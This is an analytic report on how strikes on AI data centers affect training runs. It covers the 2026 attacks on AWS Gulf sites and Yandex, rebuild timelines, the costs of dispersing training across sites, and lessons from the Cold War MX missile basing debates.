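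| Bahrain | One zone damaged in March, another disrupted in April | The whole region is unavailable, and Amazon promises its next update in early 2027 |

In the first days, Amazon estimated that restoring power and connections would take "at least a day", The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reported. More than six months later, it told customers to move elsewhere. By late October, it was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and had given no completion date, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

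The second attack on Bahrain did the most harm. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes cruise missiles, but Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, describes drones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon advised customers to move their work out of Bahrain after the March damage, and that most did so before the region went down in April. Amazon says it has tried every option for recovering the data the others left there. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers in the Emirates also lost data permanently.

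These were general cloud sites that served banks, businesses and governments, not training clusters. The slow repair is also weak evidence of how quickly a determined owner could rebuild. Amazon could serve its Gulf customers from other regions, and the war was still going on, so it had little reason to rush new equipment into buildings that Iran might hit again. A government that considered a training run vital would try to rebuild faster.

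Other companies kept building in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM found no broad work stoppages across large AI projects there worth more than $100 billion in total, though insurance costs rose sharply. Worldwide demand for equipment delayed some projects, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed others. The Emirates are reconsidering the design of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The options include spreading it across the country, putting parts underground and making buildings blast-resistant.

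### Yandex and its supercomputers

The Russian case is more relevant here because Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, trains language models on the machines involved. Ukrainian drones hit its data centers in Sasovo on October 8, 2026, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and Kaluga lost several modules, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков*. Within another week, drones also hit data centers belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and the social network VK.

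Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but it lost the use of two and part of a third in four days. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, says most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* estimates the wait for replacement equipment at up to half a year.

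Services came back much sooner than that, because Yandex moved them instead of waiting for repairs. It restored its key cloud services by October 23 and declared the emergency over on November 18. It opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest was on badly damaged equipment, and the customers had no backups.

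Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had switched its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more sites, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*. In an emergency, a state may be able to provide a powered building much faster than new equipment.

The fate of the three training machines is less clear. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) cited four specialists who believed that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so smoke from a fire could have reached them even if the flames did not. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards it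 settles on, and combustion products corrode the connections. According to the article, cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had removed them from the damaged sites. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) adds that Yandex would put them at separate sites. There seems to be no independent confirmation. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, while the specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were not yet running on October 26. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as referring to a time "once brought back online".

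If Yandex's account is true, chips can survive the loss of their building, and their owner can remove them within about two weeks. But Yandex's machines were small. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* puts their combined peak speed at about 70 petaflops (70 quadrillion calculations per second). They use Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that peaks at 19.5 trillion such calculations per second, so together they probably have about 3,600 chips. GPT-6 Astra trained on almost thirty times as many chips, each far more powerful than an A100.

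### How long the equipment takes to arrive

A one-gigawatt campus built to the proportions of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan would hold about 5,100 racks with 370,000 GPUs, along with equipment to bring in electricity and carry away heat. The lead times below, measured from order to delivery, are rough ranges for large orders around 2025. Demand has grown since, so some may now be longer.

| Item | Rough lead time |
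|---|---|
| Accelerators, with their memory | 6 to 12 months |
| Cooling plant | 6 to 12 months |
| Switchgear | 1 to 3 years |
| Large power transformers | 2 to 4 years |
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more |
| New grid connection above 200 megawatts | Over 4.5 years |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors used in accelerators. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and sell much of their output long in advance, so a developer that suddenly needs 370,000 accelerators is competing with customers who have already signed contracts.

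Large power transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a site can distribute. Manufacturers build them to order for a particular voltage and location. One can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving it can require special rail cars or road permits. Four 300-megawatt units could carry the load of a one-gigawatt campus, with a fifth as a spare. The campus also needs several hundred small transformers closer to the racks, but these are easier to find.

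Switchgear is the breakers and switches that direct electricity around a site and cut it off when there is a fault. Cooling plant includes chillers, pumps and heat exchangers. A shortage of either can leave finished buildings and delivered chips idle.

Gas turbines matter to a developer that generates its own electricity. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the largest ones, and power companies worldwide want them. Smaller turbines, some of which fit on trailers, are quicker to get but burn more fuel for the same amount of electricity.

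The wait for a grid connection is the longest in the table, but it applies to new sites. A developer that rebuilds on the same site probably keeps its right to draw power and may find most of the lines still standing. This could save years, but the attacker would already know the location.

### What a government could speed up

Lead times apply to ordinary customers who wait their turn. Much of the wait for a large transformer passes before the factory starts work on it. Before the present shortage, a buyer could get one in roughly a year. A government that moved an order to the front of the queue might therefore cut the wait, now two to four years, to about one year.

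In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Officials could also take finished equipment. If another data center is about to receive suitable transformers, diverting them could take a few months, mostly for transport and installation.

The same method works for chips. Suppose manufacturers ship enough accelerators each year for 12 gigawatts of data centers, or one gigawatt a month. A government that claimed half of the shipments could replace a one-gigawatt campus's chips in two months. It could get chips faster by taking over ones already running elsewhere, as a developer does when it moves a training run to another cluster.

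A government can use these powers only on companies within its reach, and the United States imports most of its large power transformers and much of its most advanced computer hardware. Foreign suppliers might cooperate, but an attacker could also block their shipments. A transformer built for one site's voltage may not suit another site. Diverting equipment to the damaged campus also leaves a shortage elsewhere, possibly at another of the same developer's data centers.

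China makes much more of its own power equipment than the United States does, but American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. Yandex has even more trouble getting chips, since Russia can't openly buy Nvidia's products at all. The same strike could therefore cause very different delays in different countries.

### A timeline for replacing one gigawatt

Suppose a strike destroys a whole one-gigawatt campus, and the developer rebuilds on the same land with the old plans and the old grid connection. It can order equipment while it clears the debris, and crews can put up buildings while factories make the equipment. Because these jobs overlap, their durations don't add up. The opening date depends on the job that finishes last:

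opening date = latest of (buildings finished, chips delivered, cooling delivered, power equipment delivered) + time to install and test

The table applies this rule to a developer that waits its turn and to one with government priority. The durations are assumptions chosen to fit the lead times above, and the numbers are months after the strike.

| Step | Ordinary orders | Government priority |
|---|---|---|
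| Clear the site | 0–3 | 0–2 |
| Put up the buildings | 3–17 | 2–12 |
| Cooling plant arrives | 11 | 5 |
| Accelerators arrive | 13 | 4 |
| Switchgear arrives | 19 | 7 |
| Large transformers arrive | 31 | 6 |
| Install the last equipment and test | 31–34 | 12–15 |
| Whole campus running | **34** | **15** |

With ordinary orders, the transformers arrive last, so building faster or getting chips sooner wouldn't make the campus open earlier. If the developer cut the wait for transformers from 30 months to 15, the campus would open in month 22, because the switchgear would then arrive last.

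If the rebuild gets priority, construction time determines when the campus opens. The government can divert transformers to the site, but the halls have to be built there, so the main way to save more time is to build faster. This holds even if there are no finished transformers to divert. If the factory made new ones at the front of its queue and they arrived in month 13, the campus would open in month 16.

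Developers usually start using each building as soon as it is ready, so a training run could restart on part of the campus several months before the last building is finished. The figures also exclude any delay from further attacks. In Bahrain, the second strike came about a month after the first, long before any rebuilding of this kind would have been finished.

### Comparison with the fastest builds

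Epoch AI's estimate of 22 months for the first sixteen buildings of Amazon's New Carlisle campus falls between the two cases, even though Amazon had not lost anything and could order equipment well in advance.

The best-known fast build is the first Colossus cluster in Memphis. In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, assembled 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips there in 122 days, by its own account. It started with an empty factory building and used mobile gas turbines to supplement the grid. If each chip drew as much power as the H100s that trained Llama 3.1, the cluster would have used about 170 megawatts.

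A developer could in principle replace a gigawatt by filling six such buildings at once, if it could find six large vacant ones with enough electricity at each and crews to work on all of them. It would then have six separate clusters, which it would have to link with fiber or use for different jobs. A company that had already learned to train across sites could make much better use of them than one whose software needed a single campus.

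A developer could also rebuild faster by taking over an unfinished data center. Companies in the United States have many under construction at any time, and some are only weeks from opening. The developer could lease one, or a government could reassign it, and the developer would then mainly need chips and time to install them. Yandex's new cloud zone is a small-scale example of what is possible when a usable building exists.

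Rebuilding can't do much for a run already under way, because even 122 days is longer than the 90 to 120 days that Astra's training reportedly took. In the earlier example, a 100-day run loses one of two equal sites on day 60 and the other site finishes it on day 140, more than a year before the destroyed campus reopens in the faster of the two cases above. If the run had only one site, the developer would do better to move it to a borrowed cluster or start again with a newer model design.

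The loss would affect later training runs, because the developer would have a gigawatt less computing power for 15 to 34 months while its competitors kept adding more. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept growing at its recent pace, it would more than quadruple in 15 months, so a rebuilt copy of today's largest campus would open with less than a quarter of the record capacity. The developer might well decide to put the money and equipment into a new campus instead, as long as it could find enough electricity.

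### When the chips survive

An attack might damage only the equipment that supplies a campus with power, as in Hendrycks's example of a disabled power plant. The accelerators would then sit idle but intact, so most of the investment would survive. In Epoch AI's plan, the racks for one gigawatt cost about $15 billion and the buildings about $9 billion.

The developer may not save much time, though. In the timeline above, it can skip the work on buildings, cooling and chips, but it still needs transformers and switchgear. If installing and testing them takes two months, the comparison is as follows.

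| What the strike destroys | Ordinary orders | Government priority |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campus | 34 months | 15 months |
| Only the main power equipment | 33 months | 9 months |

With ordinary orders, there is almost no difference. These figures assume the worst case, in which the campus loses all of its main transformers and switchgear and has no other source of electricity. Damage to a power line or a few pieces of equipment usually takes much less time to repair. If one power station stops, a campus on a strong grid can draw on others as long as its own connection still works, but a campus that relies on its own gas turbines can't.

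Spare equipment is the cheapest protection. If a large transformer costs around $10 million, five spares cost $50 million, less than 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building the Colossus 2 data center. The spares would need to be stored away from the transformers they are meant to replace. They could cut the wait in the table from years to the few weeks or months needed to move and install them. Electricity companies already hold some spare transformers, but few would have the right size and voltage for a given campus.

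The developer could also train with less electricity while it waits. If temporary generators or a surviving line supplied half the usual power, the developer could run at least half the racks. Cutting a chip's power slows it by a smaller proportion, at least over part of the chip's power range, so running all the chips at reduced power might train the model faster than switching half of them off.

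Moving the chips, as Yandex did, is harder at this scale. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 5,100 of them weigh about 7,000 tonnes. A large company could manage that freight, but it would have difficulty finding a place for the racks, which need liquid cooling and a gigawatt of electricity in total. Epoch AI found no underused American gas plant with a gigawatt to spare, so the developer would probably have to divide the racks among several sites, which it might have found hard to justify before the attack.

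## The price of dispersal in speed, and when it is worth paying

Splitting training across sites usually slows every run, while the protection helps only after an attack. The slowdown seems small for two sites and grows with the number of sites. When no single campus has enough electricity, splitting can make training faster, because linking sites lets the run use more chips.

### What a dispersed run costs

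The table gives rough estimates of how much dispersal would slow a run that would take 100 days on one campus. Depending on the training method, either the first slowdown or one of the next three would apply.

| Source of delay | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for gradients over dedicated fiber | Up to 5 days |
| Extra computation, low-communication training at two sites | About none |
| The same at four sites | 6 to 11 days |
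| The same at eight sites | 25 to 36 days, or possibly none |
| One of eight sites opens 30 days late | 4 days, first run only |

Epoch AI set the five-day limit in the first row when it planned its 10-gigawatt run, and a developer could shorten the wait by buying more bandwidth. Doubling the capacity of every link would cut the total wait from about four and a half days to two and a half. The trenches would already be dug, so the extra fiber and switches would cost about $150 million at Epoch AI's prices. If the plan's $150 billion of racks last four years, a day of the cluster's time is worth about $100 million, so the two days saved in one run would be worth more than the upgrade costs.

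Low-communication training costs nothing in waiting but may need more computation to produce an equally good model. The estimates in the table come from the losses that Charles and colleagues measured. In their experiments, loss fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.048, so the computation needed to close a gap is

extra computation = (higher loss ÷ lower loss)^21

In a model with 10 billion weights, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 with either one or two learners and 2.096 with four. Four learners need about 11 percent more computation to match 2.086, and about 6 percent more to match the 2.090 of ordinary synchronous training. The range for eight learners comes from a model with 2.4 billion weights.

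The penalty for four learners also didn't shrink as expected. According to the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models, four learners would match synchronous training at about 4 billion weights. But the measured penalty was 0.18 percent at that size and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. They hadn't tuned the settings of these two models individually, which may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the penalty disappears at frontier scale.

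Google's newer method looks better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports test scores mostly close to those of synchronous training, but such scores vary too much between runs to reveal a one percent difference in loss. A smaller model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16. The researchers expect larger models and more training text to reduce this gap.

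Chips can also sit idle when sites run at different speeds. In Google's test with two kinds of TPU, waiting for the slowest learner wasted enough time to stretch a 100-day run to 119 days. The grace window removes this delay.

Independent sites also make the engineering harder. If each site saves checkpoints on its own schedule, the copies may be inconsistent with one another, and engineers might have to go back to the start of the run to find a consistent set. Google's syncer therefore marks when every learner should save. It also logs the order in which updates arrive so that engineers can replay a run exactly, which addresses one of Google's earlier objections to asynchronous training.

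No public figures seem to exist for the cost of duplicated staff and spares, but the staff cost can be roughly estimated. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If every site needs 20 such posts whatever its size, at $200,000 a year per person, then splitting a one-gigawatt campus into eight sites adds $140 million a year. That is almost 4 percent of the yearly cost of the racks, so it matters about as much as the time lost waiting for gradients.

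Spare chips matter much less. Suppose 400 of a run's 100,000 chips need replacing in a typical month. To be ready for an unusually bad month, a single campus would stock about 440 spares. Eight sites would need about 510 in total, because each has to prepare for its own bad month.

Small sites can also open late. If each of eight sites has an independent 80 percent chance of opening on time, the chance that all eight do is only 17 percent. Software that can add a site during a run limits the delay, because a run on seven sites loses only an eighth of a day's computing for each day the last site is late.

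### When dispersal saves time

Splitting a run most clearly saves time when one site can't get enough electricity. Suppose a developer wants two gigawatts for a 100-day run but can get only one gigawatt at its best site until a new power line is ready. Training there would take 200 days. Adding a second gigawatt at another site would cut that to 105 days, even if linking the sites slowed training by 5 percent. More generally, a 5 percent slowdown is worth accepting whenever linking sites adds more than about 5 percent to the available chips. A large grid connection can take more than four years, so that must often be true of the largest projects. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to split projects larger than 10 gigawatts.

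Dispersal can also put idle chips to use. Douillard presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use spare capacity wherever it is, including older chips. When Google's researchers added a fifth learner to a run for half of its computation, training time fell by 10 percent, while the same addition made a simulated synchronous run 7 percent slower.

The software also saves time in ways that a developer could get on a single campus. The best known is that broken chips delay the run less. Google's researchers offer a rule of thumb that a run with eight learners loses as little time to failures as a single synchronous run with an eighth of the chips. In their simulation of 150,000 chips, eight learners would finish 100 days of work about 12 days sooner than one synchronous run with elasticity. At the lower failure rate that Meta estimated for 100,000 GPUs, however, a run would need around 500,000 chips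 to save 12 days.

DiLoCo also favors larger batches. According to the formulas of Charles and colleagues, the best batch size for a 10-billion-weight model is about twice as large with one DiLoCo learner as with synchronous training, and more than four times as large with four learners. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps, however far apart the chips are.

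A fair comparison is therefore between the best dispersed run and the best run on one campus. In that comparison, the main benefits of distance itself are access to more electricity and protection against losing any one site. A developer that needs several sites anyway to get enough electricity gets much of the protection as a side effect.

### A break-even calculation

The harder case is a developer that has enough power on one campus and would split the run only for protection. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow:

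- Splitting the run over eight equal sites delays it by 5 days for certain.
- A strike on day 60 of a 100-day run destroys one site.
- Replacement chips take 90 days to arrange, and a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere.

A single-site run would then lose 90 days and an eight-site run about 6. If *p* is the chance of a strike during the run, the expected delay is 90*p* days on one site and 5 + 6*p* on eight. Dispersal is the better choice when

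90*p* > 5 + 6*p*, or *p* > 5 ÷ 84, which is about 6 percent

That is a high threshold in peacetime, since 6 percent per run adds up to about 20 percent a year for a developer that trains without a break. Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China would delay an American bid for superintelligence by six months, but they cover every kind of sabotage over the whole project, so the chance of a missile hitting one particular run must be much lower.

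The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What changes | Chance of a strike above which dispersal pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Dispersal costs 1 day | 1% |
| Dispersal costs 25 days | 30% |
| Replacement chips take 14 days | 41% |
| Replacement chips take 15 months | 1% |

A substitute cluster that becomes available within two weeks gives a developer much of the protection that splitting the run would. A developer without one has a strong reason to split the run even if it thinks a strike is very unlikely.

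Dispersal might also deter an attack, but that hardly changes this calculation. Even if no rival would ever strike an eight-site run, the threshold would fall only from 6 percent to 5.6 percent, because losing one of the eight sites would set the run back only slightly. Deterrence matters for harms the calculation leaves out, such as deaths and the risk of war.

### Larger attacks, close races and late strikes

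An attacker that knows about all eight sites may hit more than one. The next table keeps the other assumptions and lets the dispersed developer replace its chips after 90 days too.

| Sites destroyed | Delay | Chance of a strike above which dispersal pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 days | 6% |
| 2 | 13 days | 7% |
| 4 | 40 days | 10% |
| 6 | 68 days | 22% |
| 7 | 79 days | 44% |
| 8 | 90 days | Never |

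The case for dispersal is strong unless the attacker destroys more than half of the sites. A rival willing to attack on that scale would probably also be willing to hit any substitute a single-site developer moved to, so the table may understate the value of dispersal in the worst cases.

In a race, a delay matters if it is longer than the developer's lead. Under the original assumptions, a developer that is ahead would fare as follows.

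| Lead over the rival | One site | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 days | Finishes first unless struck | Finishes second even without a strike |
| 5 to 11 days | Finishes first unless struck | Finishes first unless struck |
| 11 to 90 days | Finishes first unless struck | Finishes first either way |
| More than 90 days | Finishes first either way | Finishes first either way |

A developer with a one-month lead should accept the five-day delay even if the chance of a strike is tiny, but one with a three-day lead would lose the race if it did. A developer that is behind has less to protect, and a rival has less reason to attack it. Nobody knows the size of a lead to within a few days, but critics of MAIM think the United States and China are months apart, which would put the leader in one of the last two rows.

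If a good checkpoint survives a strike near the end of a run, a much smaller cluster can finish the work. With 5 days left, a cluster one-fifth the size of the lost campus would finish in 25 days, a delay of 20 days instead of 90. Dispersal would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a strike exceeded about 26 percent. A rival that waits until a model is almost ready may therefore achieve less than one that strikes in the middle of the run, although leaders may well fear the late strike most.

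Valuing each day more highly near the finish doesn't change this result. The five days that dispersal adds also postpone the finish, so both sides of the comparison grow by the same factor. Urgency favors dispersal only when the harm from a delay grows faster than its length, as it does when a long delay makes a developer lose its lead.

### Why a company and its government would choose differently

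A company counts the delay to its own product and the cost of its chips. If it puts the chance of a strike at 2 percent, splitting the run across eight sites saves an average of 1.7 days but adds 5 days of training time, so it will stay on one campus. Its government may worry more about a strike than about slower training, because an attack could hand the lead to a rival state and force a choice about retaliation. If the government counts each day lost to a strike as four ordinary days, the average saving at the same 2 percent risk rises to 6.7 days, which exceeds the 5-day delay, so it would want the run split.

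Competition widens the gap. A company that accepts a five-day delay falls behind domestic competitors that don't. Only a government could require every domestic developer to disperse. Under such a rule, none would fall behind the others, but all would lose five days to foreign rivals.

A company may also expect others to cover its loss. After an attack, its government might give it priority for equipment or assign it another company's data center, and the more likely that seems, the less reason it has to protect itself. Ordinary property insurance usually doesn't cover acts of war.

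A government doesn't always value dispersal more than a company does, because it already has some protection if several companies are close to the frontier. If a strike sets the leading American company back 90 days but spares a second company that was 30 days behind it, the country loses only 30 days. The government might do better to make sure that no two leading companies depend on the same region than to make each of them split its runs.

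A government that wanted dispersal could afford to subsidize it. For Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt project, five days of the cluster's time and the whole fiber network would cost about $900 million, less than half a percent of the cost of the buildings and racks. Much of that would buy something the company might want anyway, so the money would do more for survival if it paid for what a company linking sites to get electricity would skip, such as a more distant location or a full rehearsal of losing a site.

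### The reasons developers give

The companies that have explained why they split training don't mention attack. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* quotes Russinovich calling training across data centers "inevitable" at the scale companies are reaching, and gives the limits of the power grid as the reason. He also suggested that the sites would need to be fairly close together, which would make them less useful as protection. Google's announcement of Decoupled DiLoCo cites only practical gains, and Epoch AI names fault tolerance and the reuse of older hardware as a key motivation for the research at Google DeepMind and Meta.

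No frontier developer or American agency appears to have said publicly that it is splitting training runs because of possible strikes. This is weak evidence about private planning, since a company that feared an attack would have reason not to say so. The closest examples, both of which followed attacks, are the redesign the Emirates are considering for their planned campus and Yandex's plan to put its training machines at separate sites.

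## What the nuclear missile basing debates show about dispersal

From the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War, American planners looked for a way to protect land-based nuclear missiles from a surprise attack. They considered spreading the missiles out, hiding them, moving them and putting them in stronger shelters. They calculated how many aim points, or separate locations an attacker must hit, a missile force would need to survive an attack of a given size. By that arithmetic, splitting a training run across a few dozen sites offers little protection against a major power, although a training project has less demanding survival requirements than a missile force.

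### Accurate warheads and fixed silos

The United States kept its intercontinental missiles in silos, underground concrete tubes that could withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. By the early 1980s, Soviet warheads had become accurate enough to land that close. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, concluded that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its land-based force. That force had over 5,000 warheads, and firing two at every silo would take 2,094.

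Missiles with several warheads made the problem worse. The new American missile, the MX, carried ten. If two Soviet warheads could destroy an MX in its silo, the attacker would use two warheads to destroy ten, so whichever side fired first would gain.

### 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

In 1979 President Carter chose to hide the MX missiles. The fullest public analysis of his plan is *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. Each of 200 missiles would have its own group of 23 concrete shelters, spaced about a mile apart in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. A truck weighing over 700 tonnes when loaded would move the missile and 22 decoys among the shelters. A Soviet planner who didn't know which shelter held the missile would have to attack all 23.

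OTA assumed that one warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. It wanted 100 missiles to survive, and with one missile for every 23 shelters, that meant 2,300 shelters still standing. As long as the attacker has no more than one warhead per shelter, the requirement is therefore

shelters needed = 0.85 × attacking warheads + 2,300

The formula reproduces OTA's figures. The costs are in 1980 dollars and include ten years or so of operation.

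| Soviet warheads aimed at the shelters | Shelters needed | Missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 (roughly the original plan) | 4,600 | 200 | $43 billion |
| 7,000 (OTA's projection for 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62 billion |
| 12,000 (projection for 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $83 billion |

An attacker with more warheads than there are shelters can fire a second round. Because it couldn't tell which shelters the first round had missed, it would have to fire at all of them again, so attacking 4,600 shelters would take 9,200 warheads. The first round would leave about 690 shelters and 30 missiles intact, and the second would leave about 100 shelters and four or five missiles. OTA cautioned that explosions from the first round might destroy some of the second round's warheads.

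A missile defense could also force the attacker to use two warheads per shelter. The Army proposed hiding a small interceptor unit in each group of shelters to defend only the shelter that held the missile. Soviet planners wouldn't know which shelter that was, so if the unit could stop one warhead, they would need 46 warheads to destroy each missile instead of 23.

### Why the plan depended on secrecy

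The shelters could have absorbed thousands of warheads only because 22 of every 23 would have hit a decoy. If Soviet intelligence had found the missiles, 200 warheads would have been enough to attack them all.

Hiding a missile was difficult because its weight tilts the ground nearby slightly, its electrical equipment gives off heat, its metal disturbs the magnetic field and its warheads emit radiation. The decoys therefore had to match the missile in weight, balance and magnetism, and crews had to perform the same actions in the same time at every shelter. OTA considered this equivalent to a new technology and thought that nobody could be confident in it before full-scale tests. It also pointed out that the United States might not notice if the secret got out.

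Even perfect secrecy wouldn't have stopped the Soviet Union from building more warheads. Going from the original plan to the 1990 version would have cost about $19 billion and countered 4,300 more warheads, or about $4.4 million per additional warhead. The United States would also have had to commit by 1983 or 1984 to building faster, before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union would build. If it guessed too low, it could have wasted most of the money because, in OTA's judgment, a system with half as many shelters as attacking warheads would be little better than ordinary silos.

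### Why Reagan canceled the shelters

President Reagan canceled the plan in October 1981. He argued in his announcement (Reagan Library, 1981) that however many shelters the United States built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply." OTA's figures support his claim that the Soviet Union could overwhelm 4,600 shelters. They don't support his claim that the shelters would be just as vulnerable as the existing silos, since OTA counted the shelters among five workable options.

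The military was divided over the MX missile plan. The Associated Press story *MX plan to explode in controversy* (Emerald, 1981) reports that General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that Reagan had approved the program over his objections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) reports that a year later Reagan called hiding missiles "a fundamentally sound" idea but faulted its rising cost and the burden on people in the West.

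OTA expected the plan's construction to bring as many as 250,000 people into thinly populated valleys. Shelters and roads would have disturbed about 200 square miles directly, but because the region was so dry, the damage could have spread to thousands of square miles of grazing land. The Scowcroft Commission later cited local opposition as one of the plan's main drawbacks.

The shelters also complicated arms control. Treaties of the time limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, but the shelters were designed to hide the missiles' locations. Engineers therefore designed the shelter roofs with removable plugs. For an inspection, crews would fill the shelters with decoys and open the roofs so that the Soviets could check by satellite, through gaps in the decoys, that no extra missiles were inside.

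The plan also depended on a treaty to limit the number of Soviet warheads. GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that the Air Force had sized the system for a threat limited by SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. Without the treaty, GAO said, the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralize the MX.

### Dense Pack, trains and the 1983 settlement

Reagan's next proposal was almost the opposite of dispersal. In November 1982 he announced that 100 missiles would go into very strong silos placed close together at an air force base in Wyoming (Reagan Library, 1982). The plan, which became known as Dense Pack, relied on fratricide, the tendency of one nuclear explosion to destroy other warheads arriving nearby. The attacker might destroy a few missiles, but its own explosions would protect the rest. The plan would have cost an estimated $26.4 billion, much less than the shelters.

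Congress wasn't persuaded and demanded a new report, which led Reagan to appoint the Commission in January 1983. It found that Dense Pack depended on methods of strengthening silos that nobody had yet demonstrated, and on fratricide effects that scientists didn't fully understand. In April it recommended three things:

- putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos;
- developing a small missile with a single warhead, which could travel on strengthened trucks;
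- writing future treaties to limit warheads, not launchers.

Reagan endorsed the report within two weeks. He had earlier proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos while the search for a better place went on, and Congress had refused, as he complained in a press exchange kept by the American Presidency Project. The Commission revived the idea. *The Politics of Saving the MX*, an article in the New Leader, argues that the Commission's main aim was a political compromise rather than a technical solution.

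The Commission did argue on military grounds, though, that silos that were vulnerable by themselves were much safer as part of a mixed force. Soviet missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach American bomber bases much sooner than missiles from Soviet territory could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, its warheads would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the silos, leaving the United States time to fire the missiles in the silos. If it delayed the submarine launch so that everything arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off.

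The last option was to move the missiles. The MX was too large for ordinary roads, but in December 1986 the administration proposed carrying it on trains, two missiles to a train. The Los Angeles Times' *President Backs MX Deployment on Roving Trains* reports that the plan would cost $15 billion, and that if an attack threatened, the trains would leave their bases and hide along more than 200,000 miles of track. The government canceled the trains in 1991 and the small missile soon afterward, as the Cold War ended. It deployed only 50 MX missiles, all in silos.

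OTA rated small submarines as the option least exposed to Soviet countermeasures because they would both move and hide. Each submarine would also have been safe as soon as it went to sea, whereas the shelters would have given little protection until thousands had been built.

### The same arithmetic for data centers

A training site can't move or hide in the same way. Its ordinary buildings are also much easier to damage than silos, so an attacker doesn't need nuclear weapons. The Commission predicted in 1983 that accurate conventional weapons might eventually threaten fixed targets that only nuclear weapons could destroy at the time. Iran and Ukraine have already disabled several data centers with drones and missiles.

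One conventional weapon can't destroy a whole campus, so the comparison below counts salvos. A salvo is enough weapons to put one site out of action 85 percent of the time, a probability chosen to match OTA's figure for a single nuclear warhead. The comparison assumes the attacker fires without checking the results.

| | 4,600 shelters | 23 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks needed, one per target | 4,600 | 23 | 8 |
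| Targets expected to survive | 690 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Attacks needed, two per target | 9,200 | 46 | 16 |
| Targets expected to survive | 104 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A training run spread over 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's plan, would absorb 1/200 as many attacks as the shelters. Even if each salvo took 20 weapons, firing two salvos at every site would take 920 weapons for 23 sites and 320 for eight.

An attacker could need even fewer salvos, because satellites can show which data centers are still standing. If it checks before firing again, it needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2, salvos per site, which makes 27 for all 23 sites and between nine and ten for eight. It may not need to destroy every site. If the developer can't replace lost chips, delaying a 100-day run by six months requires destroying six of eight equal sites at the start, which takes about seven salvos, or 15 of 23, which takes about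 18.

Distance offers some protection that the table leaves out. Cheap drones can't cross an ocean, and the United States and China each have a limited supply of conventional weapons that can reach the other's interior. A country within a few hundred kilometers of its enemy doesn't have this protection.

#### Can the developer add sites faster than the attacker adds weapons?

Splitting a training run across more sites costs far less than building new capacity. In Epoch AI's plan, the fiber network costs about $18 million per site, and the earlier staffing estimate adds about $20 million a year. If a weapon costs $2 million, a salvo of 20 costs $40 million. Adding a site would then cost the defender roughly as much as striking it would cost the attacker, much as Reagan said of shelters and missiles. These figures are rough, and a salvo of cheap drones would cost far less.

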